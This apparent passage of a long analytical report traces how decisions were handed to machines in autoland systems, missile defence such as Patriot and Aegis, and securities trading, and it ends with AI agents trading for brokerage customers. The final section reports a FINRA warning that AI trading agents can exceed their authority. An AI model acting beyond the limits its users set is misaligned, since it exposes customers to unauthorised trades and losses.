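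In the 1950s, radio beams could guide an airliner down to about 200 feet. If the pilot could not see the runway by then, the aircraft had to climb away and often diverted to another airport. British European Airways (BEA) had much to gain from a machine that could finish the landing, because it flew between foggy European cities. British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) had less to gain because it flew to Africa and Asia.

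Britain's Blind Landing Experimental Unit demonstrated an automatic landing in 1950 and had made more than 2,000 by October 1958. Charnley, who ran the unit, writes in *Blind Landing* that its system followed radio beams, then switched to magnetic cables beside the runway and a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground.

McManus, of the aircraft maker Hawker Siddeley, sets out the vertical part. The autopilot follows the beam down to 100–150 feet, holds the aircraft's attitude steady until about 50 feet, and then begins the flare, the gentle levelling-out before touchdown. During the flare it keeps the rate of descent, in feet per second, at one-fifth of the height in feet. If h is the height and t the time in seconds, then

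dh/dt = −h/5, so h = 50e^(−t/5)

The aircraft starts out descending at 10 feet per second and slows to 2 feet per second eight seconds later, when it is 10 feet up. The loop resembles a governor's, with a set point that changes as the aircraft comes down.

American designers automated less of the landing. *Category II Landing Approach System for Turbojet Aircraft* (Saul and Wilson, 1963) describes a Douglas system that brought the aircraft down to 100 feet, where the pilot either saw the runway and landed or climbed away. Douglas kept costs down by having the pilot monitor the equipment and take over when it failed. British companies at the same symposium wanted automatic control all the way to the ground, where a pilot in thick fog could not take over if it failed.

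Lumsden's *Autoland Development for the VC10* explains that Britain's Air Registration Board required the risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing to be below one in ten million. No trial could show this, because 95% confidence would take about 30 million landings without a fatal accident. By 1980, BEA's Trident airliners had made only about 50,000 automatic landings in service. Webber and Page, of the British Aircraft Corporation, conceded that nobody could prove the figure in practice before service, and proposed to show it by analysing every fault instead.

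That analysis depended on redundancy. Suppose an autopilot fails once in 1,000 hours on average and that a failure in the last 30 seconds of a landing is fatal. These figures are invented, but they show the scale of the problem:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing control per landing |
|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 120,000 |
| Two channels, either able to land the aircraft | 1 in 14.4 billion |
| Three channels, with at least two needed | 1 in 4.8 billion |

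A single channel fails more than 80 times as often as the target allows, while either redundant arrangement fails several hundred times less often than the target allows. But this assumes that channels fail independently. If more than about one failure in 80 disables two channels together, the system misses the target however many spare channels it has.

The Spectator's *Fog Landings for Airliners* explained in 1963 that the Trident ran three channels side by side so that a comparator could find the one that disagreed with the other two and disconnect it. With only two channels, a disagreement would not show which one was wrong. The VC10, a long-range airliner that BOAC flew, carried two autopilots, each with its own monitoring channel. If an autopilot and its monitor disagreed, control passed to the other autopilot.

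Howard, of Elliott, which made the VC10's autopilot, describes how the company kept faults from spreading. The autopilot and its monitor had separate connectors, power supplies and air-pressure sensors, so that a short circuit or a blocked tube could not affect both. A comparator sent an oscillating signal only while the two agreed. A disagreement, a broken wire or a fault in the comparator stopped the signal and disconnected the autopilot, much as a dead battery turns a railway signal to stop. This design also made the analysis manageable, because engineers could concentrate on the few places where one fault might affect both the autopilot and the monitor.

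The Trident's designers matched each safeguard to the harm that a failure could do. McKinlay, of the equipment maker Smiths, explains that automatic control of pitch and roll had three channels but the rudder had only two, because losing automatic rudder control was unlikely to endanger the aircraft if the system disengaged without a jolt.

Airlines automated landing in stages. The autopilot first controlled only the flare, while the pilot kept steering. According to *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), a Trident carrying 80 passengers made the first such landing in scheduled service at Heathrow on 10 June 1965, a week after the Air Registration Board approved the system. A contributor to *Trident autoland*, a thread on a pilots' forum, dates the first Trident landing in dense fog to 4 November 1966, after about 1,500 automatic flares. Another account puts the fog landing exactly two years earlier, which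 is hard to reconcile with the 1965 approval. BOAC asked its pilots to practise in good weather, when they could see the runway and take over.

The VC10's system never completed this sequence. Lumsden reports that when one autopilot disconnected, the second was often slightly out of step, and the jolt of the changeover made it disconnect too. The backup therefore lacked the independence that the arithmetic requires. Many of these disconnections were false alarms, which engineers reduced but never eliminated. British Airways, BOAC's successor, decided in 1973 to remove the system because its fault rate was too high for landing in the worst visibility and the aircraft's routes rarely needed it.

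### Whether the order fits the principle

Taken literally, the principle that low-stakes decisions are automated first fits railways and reactors poorly. In both cases, people gave machines the rare, dangerous decisions while still making the routine ones themselves. Train drivers still chose the ordinary speed after a machine could make an emergency stop, and Fermi's team automated the reactor's shutdown while still moving a control rod by hand.

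The principle that low-stakes decisions were automated first fits train stops better if "stakes" means the harm the machine might add. A needless stop delays the train by a few minutes, and a train stop that fails to act leaves the driver no worse off than before, unless the driver has come to rely on it. But this definition judges the stakes after fail-safe design has already lowered them. Without that safeguard, a device that can override the driver of an express train would plainly be high-stakes.

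Automatic landing loosely supports the principle, because the regulator and the airlines deliberately began with the flare and with clear weather. Experience only partly justified each step. Test flights could reveal false alarms, or the overlong flares that delayed the VC10 programme, but they were far too few to reveal a one-in-ten-million fault. Confidence about such rare faults came from component failure rates and the design.

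Of the rival explanations, continuous measurement fits these cases best. In each one, an instrument continuously measured the relevant speed, temperature, position, radiation or height, which gave the machine a definite value to act on. Shortage of time fits emergency braking and reactor shutdown, but not the hourly changes at Port Arthur. Saving labour does little to explain the safety devices, because they did not replace the driver, the reactor operator or the pilot.

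Engineering records are good evidence of designs and fairly good evidence of dates, but weaker evidence of motives, because manufacturers with equipment to sell wrote most of the 1963 landing papers. Projects that lasted are also better documented. The VC10's failure is an exception, because a national airline had paid for the project in public view. Two American railways tried automatic train stops in 1902 and 1908 but never extended them, and those trials are known mainly from passing mentions in later histories.

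## Programme histories and accident inquiries: air and missile defence

A train that stops by mistake is usually safe, so a faulty railway signal can show stop. An air defence crew has no such safe default, because firing at the wrong object may kill friendly airmen or airline passengers, and holding fire may let a missile reach the people the crew is defending. Measurement is also harder than in controlling a furnace or landing an aircraft, because the computer has to work out from radar echoes what an object is and whose it is.

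American forces automated parts of the decision to fire during the Second World War, and by the 1980s they had weapons that could make the whole decision. Under the stakes-first principle, this decision should be among the last to be automated, because a mistake can kill, nobody can undo a hit, and there is little time to check.

### Dividing up the attack

In May 1943, American aircraft began dropping Fido, a torpedo that listened for German submarines and steered itself towards them. The aircrew chose the target, but the torpedo made the final approach, when the crew could no longer guide it. Fido was the first mass-produced US weapon to take over part of an attack, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) by Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence who supports such weapons.

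Air defence came next. Japanese suicide attacks off Okinawa in 1945, and then the threat of atomic bombers, persuaded the military that people needed help to direct a defence. From the late 1950s, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) combined reports from radars around the edge of the United States into tracks, which are estimates of each object's position and heading. It also showed operators which defences could reach each object, and the operators gave the order to attack. Later, SAGE could also send updates directly to the interceptors without a person relaying them.

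In SAGE, computers merged radar reports while people kept the decision to attack. This fits the idea that low-stakes decisions were automated first, but it fits an explanation based on volume equally well, because radars produce far more reports than there are attacks to order. Merging reports also carried risk, since operators who saw a wrong track could attack the wrong aircraft.

American weapons after SAGE divided the work in several ways:

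| System | Date | What the machine decides | What people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard, against nuclear missiles | 1970s | Nearly the whole engagement | The go-ahead to begin |
| CAPTOR, a deep-water mine | 1979 | Which submarine to attack, and when | Where to lay the mine and when to activate it |
| Patriot in automatic mode, on land | Available 1984, in combat 1991 | What to fire at, and when | Choice of mode, and the power to stop a shot |
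| Aegis in automatic mode, on ships | 1980s | What to fire at, and when | Choice of mode, and the power to stop a shot |

### Seconds to decide

Aegis defends US Navy ships against aircraft and missiles. Its crew can keep control of each engagement or switch on an automatic mode, in which the system selects and fires at targets while the crew watches and can override it. Work explains that the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot are for raids that would overwhelm human operators. Both systems can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

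A rough calculation shows how little time a crew may have. The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. If the ship's radar is h₁ metres above the sea and the missile is h₂ metres above it, the radar can first detect the missile at a distance, in kilometres, of about

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

A radar at 16 metres can therefore detect a missile flying at 9 metres from about 29 kilometres away. Suppose the ship must destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away, using an interceptor that flies 1 kilometre per second. These figures, and the equipment times below, are invented and do not describe Aegis.

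| | Missile at 1,000 m/s | Missile at 300 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection until the missile is 5 km away | 24 s | 79 s |
| Radar forms a track | −4 s | −4 s |
| Launcher responds | −3 s | −3 s |
| Interceptor flies 5 km | −5 s | −5 s |
| Left for the decision | 12 s | 67 s |

If an operator needs ten seconds to examine a track and approve a shot, they have just enough time to handle one fast missile, but not two arriving together. Against the slower missiles, they could approve six shots, so a raid of seven would be too many. Faster missiles and larger raids therefore both leave less time for each decision.

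In automatic mode, the ship fires instead of holding fire when the crew runs out of time. The mode doesn't give the crew any more time.

Aegis is better evidence for the speed explanation than a comparison of two different weapons, because the same crew on the same ship can use either mode, and hitting the wrong aircraft does the same harm in both. But Work describes what the automatic mode is for, not how often or in what conditions crews have used it.

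### Patriot's borrowed logic

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for defence against aircraft and missiles. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked with air defence systems for more than 35 years, tells its history in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight.

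An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to begin, its computer ran most of the battle. Hawley considers that reasonable for a system meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space.

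Patriot operates lower down, among friendly aircraft and airliners. The difference matters because the right rule for firing depends on what else is in the sky. Suppose that shooting down a harmless aircraft kills A people, and that failing to shoot at a real missile kills M people on average. If every shot hits, firing saves lives on balance when the probability that the object is a missile exceeds

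A / (A + M)

If M is 100, the threshold for firing is about 2% when the alternative is a two-seat fighter and 74% when it is an airliner carrying 290 people. For Safeguard it was close to zero, because there were few harmless objects to hit at that height and a missed warhead could cause a nuclear explosion. A firing rule that suited Safeguard could therefore be reckless in Patriot.

Studies that Hawley worked on from the late 1970s supported this concern. They found Patriot's automatic logic "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Patriot had the mode because Safeguard's logic was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. Patriot could thus fire on its own seven years before the Army relied on that ability.

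From 1988, upgrades gave Patriot a limited ability to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because such engagements are too complex and too short for a person to approve each step. The danger of hitting a friendly aircraft remained, so the need for speed explains the change better than lower stakes do.

Hawley doesn't judge how well Patriot performed against the Scuds, and he describes reports of near misses with friendly aircraft as anecdotal. By his account, the Army came home with great confidence in automatic mode and then reduced both the training and the experience of its crews. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the danger and urged caution on the people who developed the system and its training, but he "got nowhere".

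The versions of the stakes-first principle that take experience into account hold that a good record should justify more autonomy. But a good record against ballistic missiles is weak evidence of how a system will classify friendly aircraft. The Army extended its trust from the first task to the second, where it had the least evidence and the stakes of a mistake were highest.

### The shootdowns of 2003

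During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any shot. They had Patriot units put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. The F-18 was lost under this arrangement, in four steps:

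1. Electromagnetic interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare for a possible shot.
3. The units below were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target. There was no missile to find, but there was an F-18.

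Hawley thinks the officer either did not know which mode the units were in or forgot under pressure. Under the new safeguard, standby, nothing could fire until a person gave what was otherwise an ordinary order. This formally kept a human in the loop, but the officer did not realise that the order now amounted to approval to fire.

Supervision was weak for other reasons too. Automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. Crews also had to stay alert through long periods when nothing happened, which people do badly. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the official procedure.

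After the second shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017. An accident can therefore reverse automation even when the original reason for automating, the speed of the missiles, has not changed.

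### What the inquiries could establish

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley rejects this as hindsight. The crews had done what their training and commanders taught them, and Hawley doubts that they knew they had fired at an aircraft. Investigators who know that an aircraft was there can easily pick out the clues that pointed to it, but an officer at the time had to find them among everything else on the screen.

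Hawley's account is open to a similar objection. A member of the investigating team told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. People remember warnings that came true and may forget equally confident ones that did not. Operational tests between the two wars are better evidence, because they produced some of the same kinds of incident before anyone knew what would happen in 2003. However, he gives no figures for those results.

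The inquiries also leave the error rate uncertain. Hawley writes that two of 11 ballistic-missile engagements (18%) were friendly-fire shootdowns. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 52%. The count is doubtful too, because he also says Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, not a ballistic one.

Even an exact figure would leave out the occasions when Patriot tracked a friendly aircraft and correctly held fire, which don't lead to inquiries. If there were 10,000 such occasions, to take an invented number, two mistakes would mean an error rate of about one in 5,000. An inquiry can reconstruct how an order to prepare became an order to fire, but it can't establish whether human crews would have shot down fewer aircraft, or let more missiles through, over the same weeks.

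### Weapons kept on a short leash

The US military was more cautious with the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), which it developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. LOCAAS could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and attack anything that matched a target in its library. The tests succeeded, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially if the weapon searched a larger area or flew for longer. A radio link would have let a person confirm each target, but it would have added cost, and an enemy could have attacked it.

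The military did deploy a similar weapon, the CBU-105 bomb, in 1999 and used it in Iraq in 2003. A person selects a group of vehicles, and the bomb then releases 40 small munitions, each of which can choose an armoured vehicle and attack it. One bomb covers an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, while LOCAAS would have searched more than 2,000 times that area. Both weapons make the final choice of vehicle without a person, so the number of bystanders who might be within reach probably better explains why only the CBU-105 was deployed.

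The Navy's CAPTOR mine was more autonomous than either. Once placed on the deep ocean floor, it listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine, with no further human involvement. Work considers the risk of a mistake extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly crews would know where the mines were.

Each CAPTOR decision still had high stakes, since sinking the wrong submarine would kill its crew. The Navy made that error unlikely by choosing where the mine could operate. In the cost-benefit model, this lowers the machine's error rate but not the loss from each error. CAPTOR and LOCAAS therefore support a modified rule, under which people automate dangerous decisions first in places where there is little a machine could misidentify.

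The modified rule has exceptions. In the early 1980s the Navy also fielded an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that searched for its target among whatever ships were on the surface, which could include merchant ships. The Navy never used this version in combat and has since retired it.

Drones are another test because they are slower than missiles and need many people. In the war in Ukraine, one drone with a live video feed typically takes three to six people to hit a target, including a commander who decides whether to attack, according to *Defining Autonomy* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CSIS finds that no one has fielded a drone that can do all of this by itself, although it also describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. If saving labour or sparing soldiers were enough reason to automate, armies would have automated these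 attacks before missile defence. Technical difficulty probably explains much of the delay, because a missile in flight is easier to describe in rules than a vehicle hidden under trees.

### When people kept the decision

In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 civilians on board. Work attributes the mistake to overloaded human commanders, who were dealing with gunboats and what they took to be enemy aircraft near a commercial air route. He argues that more automation might have prevented it, by which he means advisory software that combines and interprets data for the crew, rather than automatic firing.

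His argument is plausible, but nobody can test it on a single event. The Vincennes already had one of the most automated combat systems at sea, and its crew still misidentified the airliner. Better software might have corrected the commanders' view of the situation, or they might have overlooked its output too.

Research also cites an analysis of American operations in Afghanistan, which found that mistaken identity caused about half of the civilian casualties. People made most of those mistakes, but they probably also made most of the identifications, so this doesn't show that machines would do better. A fair comparison would need the error rates of people and machines on similar targets. Still, Flight 655 shows that keeping a person in charge of a dangerous decision does not make it safe.

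### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its first formal policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, decades after it first fielded such weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, but the weapon may then act without a human in the loop. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

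The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Systems that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. A modern equivalent of Patriot or Aegis could therefore avoid the review, but a modern LOCAAS could not. The directive does not cover mines such as CAPTOR.

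The exemption closely matches the speed and volume explanations, because it eases the approval process where people have the least time to decide. Its restriction to equipment limits the stakes only if the machine identifies its targets correctly. In both of the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot reported a missile but hit an aircraft with people in it.

There is little public evidence about the senior review, so it is hard to tell whether it has stopped or delayed any weapon. DefenseScoop (2023) asked the Pentagon over several months how it was carrying out the reviews, but the department did not say. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits.

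In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days, followed by a review every year. It also calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers. Just Security described the update as still pending in July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline.

CSIS wants the new version to cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. That would close a gap that has existed since SAGE, whose computers carried no weapons but helped determine which aircraft an operator attacked. An operator who sees only the options on a screen may have less control than one would expect from their formal power to give the order.

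Congress may also put some of these rules into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would legally require the review process, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene, and would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The military would also have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such records would have preserved the close calls of 1991, which survive only as anecdotes, but estimating an error rate would also require a count of the engagements in which nothing went wrong.

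## Exchange data: automated securities trading

A share trade involves several decisions: what to buy or sell, where to send the order, whether to divide it, what prices to offer other traders, and which buyer to match with which seller. American exchanges and trading firms automated these decisions at different times. The record is unusually detailed because exchanges had to file rule changes with the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and several early systems had a written limit on order size. If low stakes determined what people automated first, those limits should have started low and risen as the systems proved reliable.

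### Delivering small orders

In the early 1970s, brokers on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange walked orders over to a specialist, the dealer in charge of trading in a particular share. On 1 March 1976 the exchange began piloting the Designated Order Turnaround system (DOT), later part of SuperDot, which sent small orders to the specialist electronically. *New York Stock Exchange Systems and Trading Procedures* (Hasbrouck, Sofianos and Sosebee, 1993) lists the system's caps on order size up to 1992 and describes them as policy choices, not necessarily technical limits.

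| Year | Largest market order (shares, after the opening) | Largest limit order (shares) |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 199 | 100 |
| 1977 | 299 | 500 |
| 1982 | 599 | 500 |
| 1984 | 1,099 | 30,099 |
| 1986 | 2,099 | 99,999 |
| 1989 | 30,099 | 99,999 |
| 2001 | 500,000, then 1,000,000 | 500,000, then 1,000,000 |

The cap on market orders rose about 150-fold in 13 years, as the stakes-first principle predicts. The higher cap on limit orders from 1984 also fits the principle, because a limit order's stated price restricts how bad the trade can be.

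But DOT only delivered orders. The specialist still decided how to fill them, and in 1992 took 28 seconds on average. The exchange automatically filled almost no orders except odd lots, which are orders for fewer than 100 shares. Since these are the smallest orders, the exception supports the principle that low-stakes decisions were automated first.

Small orders were also the most numerous and needed the least skill from a broker. In 1992 SuperDot carried about 75% of orders but only 28% of the shares traded. Floor brokers kept the large, difficult orders. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* says that the market improvements of the 1970s all protected the specialist's position. A cap on order size limited both the damage from a faulty system and the amount of business the floor could lose.

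According to the Federal Register (2001), the exchange wanted the last increase to make openings and closings easier, spare firms from breaking up large orders, and reduce paper on the floor. These reasons had little to do with experience, and the exchange didn't cite 25 years of reliable service.

### Filling small orders

Nasdaq had no trading floor. Its dealers, called market makers, posted prices on screens and took orders by telephone. In December 1984 the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which ran Nasdaq, introduced the Small Order Execution System. It filled customers' orders of up to 500 shares at the best posted price, without the dealer having to approve each one.

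NASD's *Small Order Execution System (SOES)* (1984) says the first 25 stocks were those with the most trades of 500 shares or fewer, so the association started where the volume was greatest. NASD's *SEC Approves Rules to Curb SOES Abuse* (1991) says the system was for orders that dealers already filled routinely and without negotiation, which also fits the written-rules explanation.

The New York exchange introduced a comparable service, Direct+, 16 years later. The SEC approved it in December 2000 as a one-year pilot for limit orders of up to 1,099 shares, according to the Federal Register (January 2001). Stakes cannot explain the delay, because a 500-share order for Apple on Nasdaq mattered no less than one for IBM in New York. Unlike Nasdaq, New York had specialists and floor brokers who earned their living by handling orders. New York's auction could also get a customer a better price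 than the posted one, which gave the exchange a legitimate reason to wait.

Direct+ began as the principle recommends, with a trial on small orders, but its cap on orders for ordinary shares then stayed at 1,099 shares. In March 2006 the SEC let the exchange remove the cap, along with a rule allowing each customer only one automatic order every 30 seconds. At that point Direct+ handled about 11% of trading volume, according to the Federal Register (2006). Finextra's *Nyse submits to electronic trading* attributes the change to pressure from Nasdaq and newer electronic markets, which were taking business from the exchange. The exchange replaced the cap with pauses in automatic trading when prices moved too far, which limited the combined effect of many orders rather than the size of each one.

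Competition also raised the caps on automatic orders for options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. In June 2000, the Pacific Exchange applied to fill orders of up to 100 contracts automatically. It could not yet have had any experience with its previous increase, from 50 to 75, because the SEC did not approve that one until November.

Nasdaq raised its cap on order size and later lowered it. By 1988 the cap was 1,000 shares for the busiest stocks, and market makers had to accept up to five such orders in a row. Some traders learned to send orders just after news broke, before a dealer could change the posted price. Others evaded the cap by splitting large orders, a practice NASD complained about in *Notice To Members 88-61* (1988). In January 1994 NASD cut the cap to 500 shares and the compulsory run of orders from five to two, according to its *SEC Approves New Small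 Order Execution System Rules* (1994). This reduced a dealer's required exposure from 5,000 shares to 1,000.

The Los Angeles Times (1995) reports that the fast traders replied that they used the system because dealers often refused to trade with them in the ordinary way. The SEC let the restrictions lapse a year after they began. *Securities Market Operations*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, says that the association also tried and failed twice to abolish automatic filling. The dealers wanted a lower cap because of their experience with the system, but that experience had not persuaded the regulator, which also had to consider customers.

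### Baskets and slices

Program trading means buying or selling a basket of shares as a single trade. One common form, index arbitrage, exploits gaps between the price of the shares in an index and the price of a futures contract on that index. Suppose a basket of shares in 500 companies costs $30 million while the matching futures sell for $30.2 million. A trader who buys the basket and sells the futures gains $200,000 before costs, if all 500 orders reach the floor before prices move.

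SuperDot could deliver 500 orders in time, which brokers on foot could hardly do. Even with a cap of 2,099 shares per order, 500 orders could add up to more than a million shares, so a network that the exchange had opened to small orders could carry very large trades in pieces. By 1993 the exchange required firms to send program orders over dedicated lines. It also restricted some program orders on days of sharp price movements, under a policy it adopted after the 1987 crash.

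Large orders for a single stock took longer to automate. A pension fund that wanted 30,000 IBM shares might once have hired a floor broker to buy a few at a time, to avoid driving up the price. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) describes how computer programs took over this work, choosing the timing, price and size of each piece. These programs handled almost no trading in the late 1990s and about a third of American volume by 2007. The paper attributes the change to electronic markets, which made it easier and cheaper for a program to imitate a floor broker.

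An algorithm could split the pension fund's order into 300 orders of 100 shares, each small enough for DOT to have handled on its first day. No single one matters much, but if the algorithm consistently trades too fast, the fund overpays on all 30,000 shares.

### Automated quotes in New York

Until 2003, specialists at the New York Stock Exchange published their best buying and selling prices by hand. The exchange then introduced Autoquote, which updated these prices whenever there was a relevant change in the waiting limit orders. The decision was simple, frequent and followed a fixed rule, so its automation is consistent with nearly every explanation of the order. Autoquote also gave trading algorithms faster information, which made them more useful.

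Hendershott and colleagues used Autoquote to test whether algorithms made trading cheaper. Algorithmic trading grew and trading costs fell between 2001 and 2005, but the two trends might have been unrelated. The exchange switched stocks to Autoquote in stages, so the researchers could compare stocks that had it with stocks that didn't have it yet. Anything that affected the whole market would affect both groups.

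"Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?" estimates algorithmic trading from the number of electronic messages relative to the value of shares traded, because its data didn't show whether a person or a computer had sent an order. Among the largest fifth of its 943 stocks, messages rose from about 35 a minute to about 250 over five years, and the trading value per message fell from around $7,000 to $1,100. The paper uses the extra messages that Autoquote produced to estimate the effect of algorithms on spreads. The quoted spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and the effective spread measures what traders pay relative to the midpoint of those prices.

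Both spreads narrowed for large companies. For smaller ones the study found no significant effect, but Autoquote was also a weaker test there.

Suppose the midpoint is $100 and a buyer pays $100.03, which puts the seller 3 cents ahead. If the midpoint then rises to $100.02, the seller loses 2 of those cents and keeps 1. Under Autoquote, the part lost to such price moves fell sharply, so traders paid less overall. The part kept by sellers and other suppliers of quotes rose, so they captured some of the benefit, perhaps because few firms yet had good algorithms.

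Message counts measure automation imperfectly, because firms can send more messages by changing strategy without automating anything new. The method also assumes that Autoquote affected spreads only through algorithms, although faster price updates could have helped human traders too. And a comparison over a few months in 2003 is poor evidence about rare failures.

### Races lasting millionths of a second

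High-frequency trading firms use computers to trade very rapidly, often for tiny gains. One of their methods, latency arbitrage, means profiting from public information by reacting to it before anyone else. With invented prices, a race goes like this:

1. A firm has a standing offer to sell a share in London at 500p.
2. The price of a related asset jumps, and every fast firm's computer calculates that the share is now worth 501p.
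3. The seller's computer sends a message cancelling the offer. Rival computers send orders to buy at 500p.
4. The exchange processes the messages one at a time. If the cancellation comes first, the seller escapes. Otherwise the first buyer gains about a penny a share, and everyone else receives a notice of failure.

Ordinary market data omit failed messages, so researchers could see only the winner of each race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the full record from the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in autumn 2015, about 2.2 billion messages.

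The researchers found 537 races a day in the average FTSE 100 stock, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5–10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these stocks, and six firms had 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses. The average race was worth about £2, or just over half a tick (a tick is the smallest permitted price step), which comes to roughly £1,070 per stock per day. The researchers estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across all the world's stock markets.

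The usual winning margin in automated trading is at most 10 millionths of a second. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 20,000 times as long. People can choose the program, set its limits and switch it off, but they cannot approve each trade.

Speed matters in trading as it does in missile defence, but for a different reason. A ship's crew has seconds to decide because of how fast the missile flies, whereas traders have microseconds because other traders bought faster computers and exchanges process messages one at a time. Aquilina and colleagues argue that exchanges could instead collect orders over short intervals and match them in frequent auctions, which would remove the reward for being slightly faster. Speed also cannot explain the first steps, since the specialists of 1992 were still taking 28 seconds, but it better explains why firms kept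 automating once their rivals had done so. Firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the quotes that traders hit in races but did only about 20% of the hitting.

### Small trades and large positions

Individual high-frequency trades fit the stakes-first principle well. A typical race between trading firms is worth £2. The market price a second later shows whether the trade was a good one, and about a fifth of races lose money. The firm can usually resell what it bought at a small cost. The other side of the trade may also benefit. Hasbrouck and Saar (2013) found that more high-speed activity increased the number of shares on offer and reduced short-term volatility.

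The firm's exposure can still be large. Suppose a program joins one race a minute in each of 100 stocks, buying £5,000 of shares each time, and a fault stops it from selling. After an hour it has made 6,000 purchases and holds £30 million of shares. If prices fall by 2%, the firm loses £600,000. Undoing one purchase is easy, but selling £30 million of shares quickly pushes prices down, especially if rival programs are selling too. Knight Capital's losses in 2012 and the sudden market fall of 2010 were real cases of trouble on this scale.

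Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage also costs other traders about £50 on every £1 million of shares traded, or 0.005%. They calculate that eliminating it would cut the cost of trading by 17%, although they accept that electronic markets have made trading cheaper overall.

The size cams measured stakes by the single order, although many small orders could together carry high stakes. Traders split large orders to fit under Nasdaq's cap, and program traders sent hundreds of permitted orders at once. The history of trading therefore supports the claim that small decisions were automated first, but not the claim that the machines had little power to do harm.

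Exchange data cannot show why firms adopted these systems. Firms that automated to save wages, react faster, make fewer mistakes or keep up with a rival might all send the same messages. Exchanges gave reasons in their rule filings, but they wrote the filings to win approval, and those reasons explain the exchanges' decisions better than the trading firms' decisions.

### AI models with brokerage accounts

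Since 2026, some brokers have let general-purpose AI models place trades for ordinary customers. In September the American broker Robinhood offered agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that a customer can tell an agent to buy $200 of a stock, or to look for opportunities overnight. The agent has a separate account, and the customer can limit how much it trades at a time and choose whether to approve each trade.

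More than 150,000 customers had already opened such accounts through an earlier, more technical version. Robinhood counts nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. If they all came from those accounts, each account would average about 200 a day, so the figure may include more than completed trades.

Other brokers vary in how much they permit. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has let AI assistants trade within limits set by the user since June 2026, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). The same article reports a warning from FINRA, the NASD's successor, that agents can exceed their authority. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) reports that Charles Schwab began a pilot in October with a single AI model and barred it from moving client funds.

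Large hedge funds describe a more limited role for AI. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that AI agents do research at Citadel and Bridgewater. Citadel encourages the teams that analyse companies to use AI to challenge their ideas, rather than have it come up with investment theses independently.

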